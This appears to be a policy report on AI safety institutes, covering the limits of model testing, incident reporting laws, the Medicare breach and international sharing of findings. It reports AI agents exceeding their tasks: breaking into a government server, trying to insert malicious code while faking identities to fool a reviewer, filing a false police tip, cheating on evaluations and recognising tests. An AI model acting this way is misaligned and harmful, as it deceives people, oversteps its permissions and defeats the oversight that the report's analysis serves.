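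### What the tests miss

Some models can tell that someone is testing them. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent called OpenClaw, running in an isolated environment, had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. In experiments in 2025, AISI found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when asked to, but at that time it had not seen any do so unprompted.

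Tests can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats by finding the answer through an unintended shortcut. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers can catch some of it by reading the record of what the model did, but a run of 100 million tokens is far too long for a person to read in full. AISI has released software to help testers check these records.

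Tests and trends also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the next models exceeded even that trend. By late July four closed models and one Chinese model had completed The Last Ones range at least once, so AISI needed harder ranges to tell the best models apart. An institute that builds good tests and then loses its specialists may have little of use a year later.

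The tests cover few languages and local conditions. AISI's June 2026 benchmark, which tests whether AI systems admit to being AI, covers five languages. That is more than many tests cover, but a tiny share of the languages people speak. The hacking ranges copy corporate networks, so they are most useful to organisations with similar networks. A mobile-money company or a rural clinic that relies on messaging apps would learn less from them.

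### The July 2026 testing incident

The Mythos 5 incident began in July 2026 during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. In ten of the runs, AI agents went beyond their task and took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

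Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they were trying to complete a difficult task that sometimes looked impossible because of a mistake in the instructions. The testers had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving the system. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour.

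AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and, with help from the NCSC, made three changes, which it described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tests no longer have internet access by default, AISI monitors them while they run, and it has redesigned them on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. AISI also planned an independent review by the non-profit evaluator METR.

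By 1 October, after a pause of about two months, the institute could resume most of its testing. Defenders can expect four to seven months' warning, so the pause was equal to a large part of that time. An institute with a handful of engineers would probably have needed longer to make the same changes, and its government would have had fewer new test results to act on in the meantime.

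## How an AI incident is reported and handled

Responding to an AI incident involves the same steps CSIRTs already use for cyberattacks, though AI makes each somewhat harder: detection, notification, triage, finding the cause, containment, recovery and a public account. When a hacker breaks into a hospital, the hospital is usually among the first to notice, and it calls for help. After an AI incident, the first to know may be the company that built the model, which may be in another country and have no duty to tell anyone.

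### From detection to a public account

A website's log records the address and time of a request, but not whether the sender was an AI agent, what somebody had asked the agent to do, or what else it had tried. For a closed model, that missing information is on the developer's computers, so the developer may have to detect the incident. For an open-weight model, the victim and its computer security incident response team (CSIRT) usually have to detect it.

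Whoever notices the incident then has to decide whom to tell. A software flaw goes to the people who run the software, a leak of personal data to the privacy regulator and a crime to the police. A model that hacks a server during an ordinary research task could concern all of them, so the report can easily go to the wrong place. A useful first report also includes details a CSIRT rarely has to ask for, such as which version of the model was involved, whether it is still running and whether the developer is keeping the logs. Developers update their models often, so the exact version may be hard to recover a few months later.

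In triage, a CSIRT ranks incidents by what the intruder reached and how much damage is likely. An AI incident that does almost no damage can still be serious, because thousands of copies of the same model may be running elsewhere, and another copy may reach a more important system. Responders therefore also need to know whether the model has done this before and whether other models would do it too. A CSIRT usually can't answer those questions, but an institute that has tested the model sometimes can.

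Investigators next have to find out how the intruder got in and, if the intruder was an AI model, why it tried. Server logs can help show how it got in. To explain the model's behaviour, investigators need its instructions, the tools it could use, a record of what it did and often the model itself, so that they can repeat the task. Because models behave a little differently each time, one repeat proves little. If a model misbehaves in one run in 100, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has only a 63 per cent chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.99^100), and needs about 300 runs to raise that to 95 per cent. The developer can run these tests most easily, but an institute with access to the same version of the model can run them independently.

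A victim contains an ordinary intrusion by patching the flaw, blocking the attacker and changing passwords, but these steps protect only that victim. To protect everybody else, the developer of a closed model has to stop the agent, cut off its internet access or withdraw the model. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office may be able to order a withdrawal, but an institute can only ask for one. Withdrawal also harms firms that rely on the model, because they lose it with little warning. With an open-weight model, defenders can only protect the likely targets.

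Recovery starts with restoring systems from clean copies. An organisation that was itself using the faulty AI system also has to find the decisions the system got wrong. For instance, a hospital whose software ranked urgent patients too low has to recheck the list and call those patients. Meanwhile, the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and somebody should check that the change works before the model goes back into use. An institute can do this check well because it is ordinary evaluation work.

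The victim of a cyberattack can write most of the public account. In an AI incident, knowledge is divided between the victim, which knows what happened to its server, and the developer, which knows what its model was doing. Each has a reason to describe its own part favorably, but an outside investigator with both sets of records could check one against the other. Britain's institute and Anthropic came close to this when they published paired reports on the Mythos 5 testing incident, though the institute was a party to the incident as well as an investigator.

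### What developers have to report

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. The EU and California laws are in force, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
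| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where the incident happened | Postponed, for most systems to December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | In force since January 2026 |
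| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | State office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without "undue delay" but doesn't define the term. The deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. It gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The count starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be short. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

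California's threshold for reporting is much higher. Under SB 53, developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report a death or injury caused by the theft of a model's parameters or by the developer losing control of the model. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, they must report it only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer is not covered.

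None of these laws creates a general duty to notify the government of a country affected by an incident. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because an American company that sells its model in Europe must report to a foreign authority in Brussels, but the Act does not require the company to tell Australia or Kenya. Under California's SB 53, when people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can include a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If those people were in Nairobi, a lawyer could argue that the appropriate authority was Kenyan, but the law does not say so explicitly. SB 53 allows California's officials to share reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments.

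The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has tried to standardise incident reports. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the kind and severity of harm, who suffered it, the economic sector and details of the AI system. Most of the criteria are optional, and the framework sets no deadline and does not require anyone to submit a report. It could still help officials notice patterns, since they are unlikely to connect two similar cases if one country files its case under hacking and another under spam. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm an "AI hazard" rather than an incident. Laws that require reports only for serious harm leave out most hazards, although near misses are often the earliest sign of trouble.

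### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites in June 2026, and no law set a deadline for the company to tell Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed chronology based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website run by an agency called Services Australia, which had statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and listed other files. It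 also created a small test file and read it back.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor. But the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it, so a malicious intruder using the same flaw might have done much more damage. OpenAI eventually named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

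| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
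| 19 September | The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The breach is public and the government orders a review | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's recommendations | 144 |

(Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.)

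OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. In July another incident, involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, led the company to search its records of earlier training and testing. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which explains some of the delay, but not why OpenAI did not monitor more closely in June, when it gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the live internet.

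The company then took another 29 days to write. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI misbehaviour, reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The flaw was still there in September, and anybody else who found it could have used it. A two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia close it, and the full account could have followed later, as it does under the EU's code of practice.

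When OpenAI did write to Services Australia, it used an address for public reports of security flaws. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and staff found it on Friday afternoon during their daily check of the inbox.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. Better coordination in Canberra could have saved about a week. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, starting on 12 August, would have saved nearly four weeks. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows about the incident. A developer that searches its logs less often will find out later, so a reporting law also needs to require monitoring.

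The existing laws would probably not have required a report even if they had applied to Australia. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and OpenAI has described nothing that would meet California's test for deception. The EU's definition of a serious incident also seems to exclude the case, although the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches shows that its drafters considered hacking. An American developer could therefore have followed the main AI reporting laws without telling any government about an agent that broke into a foreign state's computers.

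### What Australia's agencies did

Services Australia treated the email as a report of a software flaw, and handled the flaw reasonably well. Its security team began checking the flaw on Monday 14 September and strengthened the system while it investigated. By Tuesday it had confirmed the problem with help from the agency's own penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. The same day it told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that also leads the country's technical cyber defence.

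The email also reported something more unusual: an AI company's unreleased model had broken into a government server. This news spread more slowly. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates responses to major cyber incidents, all learned of it nine days after OpenAI wrote. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. Services Australia took 12 days to ask for them, according to the Guardian's timeline, as relayed by Bot Mutiny.

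The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, reached a similar conclusion. It found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, and that the government's own procedures were "well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity" but could not recognise a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the breach was novel, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. An AI institute is supposed to resolve such doubts, but nobody asked the institute for more than a week.

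The government wrote in *Keep Australians safe*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, that the institute would "monitor, test and share information on emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms". That brief was wide enough to cover the breach, but there is no public sign that the institute's staff helped investigate while Services Australia was containing it. They joined the review afterwards with ASD, the coordinator and Services Australia, under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. The institute was then less than a year old. An older one might have had a closer relationship with OpenAI, but it would still have depended on OpenAI or Services Australia to tell it about the breach.

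OpenAI's agent exposed an ordinary problem with old government computers as well as a new one with AI. By the end of September the government had ordered departments to urgently check the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The government had some earlier warning, because an audit had found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

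The public learned of the breach in stages. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure on 24 September. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The government at first published only the review's 18 recommendations, and Albanese suggested that it withheld the rest for national security reasons. The review's findings on the government's own procedures came out later.

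### What the government proposed

On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory duties for developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents to the government quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks. Australia would keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies, much as South Korea does, but the institute's tests would no longer be optional for developers.

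The government plans to put a bill to parliament in 2027, but much is still undecided. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. Ministers went further in their announcement, but they did not define "rapidly" or say how serious an incident must be to require reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties the government was considering, including security controls at all stages of development and deployment. That duty matters in a case like this because the agent was internal and OpenAI had not released it. If the controls included monitoring, they would also address the 54 days that a notification deadline cannot affect.

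Two of the review's recommendations conflict. One asks officials to consider making it a crime for a company to let its model cause harm that reasonable steps would have prevented. The other asks them to make timely reporting easier, for instance by protecting what developers disclose. A company that fears prosecution will report later and say less. The review suggested modelling the protection on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that companies give its cyber agencies about an attack. This could work if the protection covers the report and leaves prosecutors free to gather their own evidence. But without a penalty, a company has little to lose by waiting. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that fines were not enough either, because AI companies are too rich to be hurt by them.

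Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a more practical objection by asking where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. A 72-hour reporting deadline is of little use to a regulator with nobody who can interpret a model's logs.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller case from July 2026 shows that an AI incident can fall outside cybersecurity. During Anthropic's own tests or internal use, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

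In Philadelphia, the website accepted the agent's tip as it was meant to accept tips from strangers. The agent didn't break in, so there was no flaw to patch and a CSIRT would have had little to do. The possible harm was also different, since detectives might have wasted time on the tip or suspected an innocent person. Only Anthropic's records could show that a model had sent it. The spam label prevented harm this time but also made the police less likely to discover the cause themselves.

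Both developers found the problem late, by looking back through their records. The national border explains only part of Australia's long wait, since the Philadelphia police are an American force dealing with an American company. A false tip that hurt nobody would not have triggered California's law either.

### What an institute can speed up

An institute can save the most time in triage. If someone at Services Australia had phoned Australia's AI Safety Institute on 11 September, its staff could have explained within hours why an agent hacking a server unprompted was more than a software flaw, and which questions to put to OpenAI. This requires no new law, but agencies would need an instruction to forward any report that mentions an AI model, and the institute would need someone available to answer, including on a Friday afternoon.

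The institute can also speed up notification a little, because a developer that already deals with its testers knows whom to call and is less likely to write to a public inbox. This helps only once the developer has decided to tell the government. In OpenAI's case, it might have saved a day or two out of 83.

How much an institute can help find the cause of an incident depends on its access to the model and the records. If its engineers have the version of the model involved and the original instructions, they can repeat the task and check the developer's explanation. Otherwise, they can test only the public version with its safeguards in place. A law could require developers to preserve logs and model versions after an incident and hand them over on request. A voluntary agreement could set the same terms, but it would work only as long as the company kept to it.

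Governments depend on the developer to detect an incident inside the company, give them the first notice of it and withdraw a closed model. When the developer is unwilling or slow, they depend on legal duties to make it act. Australia's proposals at least partly cover detection and notice. It is less clear whether the new regulator could make a company in California switch off a model, and the ministers did not list such a power in November. If a model were still attacking Australian systems when the report arrived, that power would matter more than the reporting deadline.

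## How findings and warnings pass between countries

Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to write to it. Governments usually learn of another country's test results the same way, when someone who has them decides to share them. Institutes exchange methods and some results through the international network and bilateral agreements. Cyber and intelligence agencies pass on the most sensitive findings in secret. All other states depend on what these bodies publish.

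### What the international network does

Officials and technical experts from nine countries and the European Union launched the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with little agreed beforehand. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written just before the meeting, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out that the founding statement from Seoul set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement listed only activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and exchanging evaluations. CSIS wanted firm deliverables and timelines because cooperation takes up staff time.

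In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), the members also promised to share research findings, results of their own evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". Each member decides what is appropriate. The network has no power over AI companies or its own members, so it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or Britain to show Kenya a test result.

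Its most practical work has been a series of joint tests. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results. When a minister compares a British score with a Japanese one, the gap may therefore come from how the tests were run rather than from the models.

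Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. Members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and kind of harm. The testers also used an AI model to grade the answers, but comparison with human grades showed that it was not always reliable.

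The third exercise, held later in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on how to run such tests than on how well the models did.

These exercises helped members measure models more consistently. Kenya has no institute, but by taking part it got models tested in one of its national languages, which foreign testers would otherwise have had little reason to do. However, none of the exercises was designed to warn members about a dangerous new model. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the third focused on method.

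The network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and made Britain its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explained that the network had refocused on the science behind evaluation, and gave the purpose as "to build trust and support confident adoption". That aim is more commercial than the one in the original mission statement, though the members' joint work had been mostly about measurement from the beginning.

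In September 2026, the United States asked American companies to hold new models back from the British institute, even though the institute was the coordinator of a group to which the United States also belonged.

Members exchange more detailed results in pairs. The United States and Britain signed an agreement on close collaboration in April 2024, and Britain had made separate arrangements with Canada and France before the network first met, according to CSIS. The American and British institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within 11 days of the model's release. A ten-member group that has to agree on its methods first would struggle to work that quickly.

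### Deciding what to share

A detailed test result can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose testers find that a model cannot get from a hospital's email server to its patient records until they give it a certain tool. Naming the tool in a report would help the hospital's security staff block it, but would also let criminals know what to download.

In a paper on what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the network, Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, gives three reasons for sharing. Institutes that agree on methods place fewer conflicting demands on companies, openness builds trust, and other institutes can contribute sooner if they don't have to repeat the same work. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A company whose secrets leak may stop cooperating, and leaked results may point attackers towards methods they had not thought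 promising.

Thurnherr also warns against sharing too much, because if every institute adopts the same methods and none repeats another's tests, a mistake in one method will affect every institute's results. Araujo and colleagues had worried about the opposite problem, that too many institutes would run the same tests.

Under Thurnherr's rule, an institute should share useful information with the whole network unless the information includes company secrets and the institute would lose a developer's trust by sharing it, or a leak could help someone misuse AI or catch up with the leading developers. In either case, the institute should keep the information from the network for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. If it is unclear whether either exception applies, the institute should decide case by case.

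| Category | What it covers | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on building an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research results; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed test methods; test results on models already released | Decide case by case |
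| "High trust" | Reports of cyberattacks on AI developers; test results on unreleased models; access to those models; trained parameters and other company secrets | Keep from the network for now; perhaps share with a trusted ally |

Whether to share findings in the grey area depends largely on their level of detail. Britain's institute publishes its estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, but not the details of its most dangerous tasks. A hospital can use those figures to plan, and an attacker learns much less from them than from a full transcript. Thurnherr notes that even a risk estimate can give a criminal a reason to seek access to a model, but criminals are likely to have noticed by the time an open-weight model matches the best closed ones.

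The recommendation on unreleased models is harder to apply in 2026 than it was when Thurnherr wrote. If an institute waits for general release before sharing its results, and the release comes three weeks after the tests, the other members lose three weeks of warning. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and with a launch like that, an open model with similar skills might appear before the general release does. The first use by any outside customer would be a better trigger for sharing, since by then the developer has already accepted some risk of the model's abilities becoming known.

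The framework also starts from what Britain and the United States would gain, so a recipient's need counts only indirectly. For example, it puts a report of stolen model parameters in the high-trust category because the report might reveal a developer's weak points, yet people using the stolen model may attack hospitals anywhere. Thurnherr accepts that institutes could share less detailed reports, and a short notice of a theft would be enough for many defenders to prepare.

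Thurnherr calls the proposal tentative and expects it to need frequent revision, for instance if the institutes gain legal power to demand information. The institutes would then depend less on the companies' goodwill, which would weaken one of the main reasons for withholding results.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A much more serious finding tested these principles in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them) that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography,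 which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

| Date | Who learned of the findings | How |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | US government | The two companies reported them |
| Secret, by 3 December | Britain's NCSC | Its US partner told it through classified channels |
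| Secret | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Somebody briefed it, according to its chief executive |
| 2 December | The public | US agencies issued a warning and eight technology companies endorsed it |
| 3 December | The public | The NCSC confirmed a new and valid discovery |
| 5 December | The public | The two companies described their part in it |

Britain is the only foreign government that has confirmed getting a private briefing. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, described the classified channel to journalists. He did not say when the news arrived. The NCSC issued its own public notice on the same day as the American warning, so it probably knew something beforehand.

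Other governments followed with their own advice. Australia had joined the public call by 3 December, according to Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, made a similar appeal on 3 December, as Teraz.sk reported in *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). Canada published its notice on 5 December. These notices don't prove that the three governments had a briefing, because an agency could write the same advice after reading the American warning.

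The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) mentions only research that "could affect the security of some types of cryptography". This wording doesn't show whether the agency knew more, since it would probably have written the same thing to protect a secret. Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so a briefing is likely. There is less reason to assume one for Germany, which is not a member.

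The confirmed route to Britain ran between cyber and intelligence agencies, and there is no public sign that the international network or the AI institutes passed the news on. This fits Thurnherr's advice to keep such material out of the network and perhaps share it with trusted allies. Sharing through intelligence channels also limits what an ally can do with the information. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery and why its details were secret were "for NSA", the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service. By convention, a country that receives shared intelligence needs the originator's consent to pass it on, so a small state on good terms with Britain couldn't simply ask it for the details.

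#### What the public could work out

The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also told them to find and remove several older methods, some of them widely used to secure websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The guidance contained no claim that anyone had broken these methods. For systems that could not yet change, the NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

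Specialists soon read more into this, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their conclusions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list of flagged methods that the discovery might be an attack that runs on ordinary computers against 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him much the same about one such curve. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

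So the secrecy was uneven, because a hostile intelligence agency employs people who can draw Valsorda's inference within hours, whereas a finance ministry in a small state probably doesn't. Withholding the methods still makes sense, since breaking an algorithm takes much more than knowing it is weak. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. There is less reason to withhold the algorithm's name if the published guidance already hints at it.

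Anthropic was more open about a different result in the same week. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after first showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Independent experts could read the work and report that it did not threaten cryptography in use, and anyone in the world could see both the result and their assessment. Anthropic could publish the attack because it needed a kind of quantum computer that does not yet exist.

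Many people confused the two announcements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes experts struggling to judge the threat from mixed messages while cryptocurrency prices plunged. By Saturday a US official was assuring the public that "bank accounts are not being drained". Soghoian thought the panic could also do practical harm, because organisations that rush to replace their encryption may knock important systems offline.

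#### What a state without a briefing loses

An unbriefed state knows that it should move to post-quantum cryptography, but not how fast to move or where to start. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward by years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC, which has been briefed, kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Canada gives its high-priority systems until 2031. An official elsewhere can't tell whether the companies know of a greater danger or can simply move faster than a government.

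The order of work also depends on the missing detail. If the weakness affects only elliptic curves, a ministry with old equipment could switch to 3,072-bit RSA to gain time. If it also affects RSA, the switch would be wasted effort. The best public evidence is the NSA's stopgap, which suggests that RSA with large keys is still adequate but is not a statement that RSA is safe.

Delay matters most for information that must stay secret for years, such as diplomatic messages and medical records. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Better encryption in 2027 will not protect messages that somebody copied in 2026. Each month between the private report and the public warning therefore did some harm to states that had not received the report, but outsiders cannot calculate how much while the discovery dates are secret.

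Other governments may find future findings even harder to obtain. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that any further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. Other governments would then learn of a weakness only when the NSA allowed it, and the NSA has a reason to delay because it also breaks codes.

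### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The Five Eyes agencies took a more open approach in June, when they issued a joint public warning about attacks carried out with AI. *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat "crises"* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the agencies urged organisations to strengthen their defences before an incident grew into a major operational and financial problem. Because the warning was public, the governments of Zambia and Bolivia could read it as soon as the French government could.

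The agencies could publish the five governments' joint statement freely because it revealed no secrets. Developers and institutes had already described in public how well the newest models could hack. For the same reason, the statement was of limited use to experts, who already knew AI was speeding up attacks and needed to know which attacks, and how soon. It was probably more useful than another technical report to an official who had to persuade a reluctant treasury to pay for better security.

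In December the agencies did not issue a joint text at first. The American and British agencies published on the same day, the Australian agency by the next day, and the Canadian agency three days after the Americans. A joint text like the one in June would have given outsiders one set of instructions and reduced the confusion, even if the agencies had still refused to name an algorithm.

### What reaches everyone else

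States outside the private circles get warnings from public advisories and the tests that institutes publish. They can also use two slower sources, the *International AI Safety Report* and the work of the United Nations.

| Channel | Who can use it | Delay | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | The holder's chosen allies | Secret, but usually ahead of the public | Enough to confirm the finding, under tight limits on its use |
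| Joint test by two institutes | Their governments, then the public if they publish | Days to weeks after they get the model | Results for each task |
| International network | Its ten members | Often months | Mostly methods |
| Published institute tests | Anyone | Weeks or months after a model's release | Success rates, costs and lag |
| Public advisory | Anyone | None once issued, but the private delay before it may be long | General instructions |
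| *International AI Safety Report* | Anyone | Up to a year or more | A review of published research |
| UN scientific panel | Anyone | About a year | A summary for policymakers |

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most thorough public survey of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around 30 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, have nominated experts to advise on it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It is a good way for a new official to learn which risks have solid evidence behind them and where researchers disagree.

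The annual report is too slow to serve as a warning about a particular model. A new finding waits six months on average for the next edition, and longer if it arrives after drafting has finished. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so criminals may have an open model with a given skill before the report describes that skill in a closed one. The writers issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025, which helped, but these also relied on published evidence, so a secret finding like the one about cryptography would not appear in either the report or the updates.

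In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence once a year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss that evidence, and scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026. States without an institute can take part and ask why they learned of a threat so late. But the panel reviews research and does not test models, so its annual summary will probably be no faster than Bengio's report.

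Outsiders can learn a good deal about open-weight models from public sources. When Britain's institute published its December findings on Kimi K3.1 Pro, about a month after the weights came out, a bank in Nairobi could read the same success rates and costs as a bank in London. Outsiders are at a much greater disadvantage with closed models and secret discoveries, where they often can't tell whether silence means that there is no danger or that nobody has decided to tell them.

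## What states without an institution lack when threats and incidents arise

The argument for giving every state an AI security institute is that lacking one causes a series of linked failures. Nobody in government can interpret a technical warning about a new model, and a developer that discovers somebody misusing its model has no government contact to report it to. When something goes wrong, officials can't tell whether an AI system or an ordinary fault caused it, so they take longer to contain the damage. Afterwards nobody writes down what happened, so the state is just as unprepared for the next incident.

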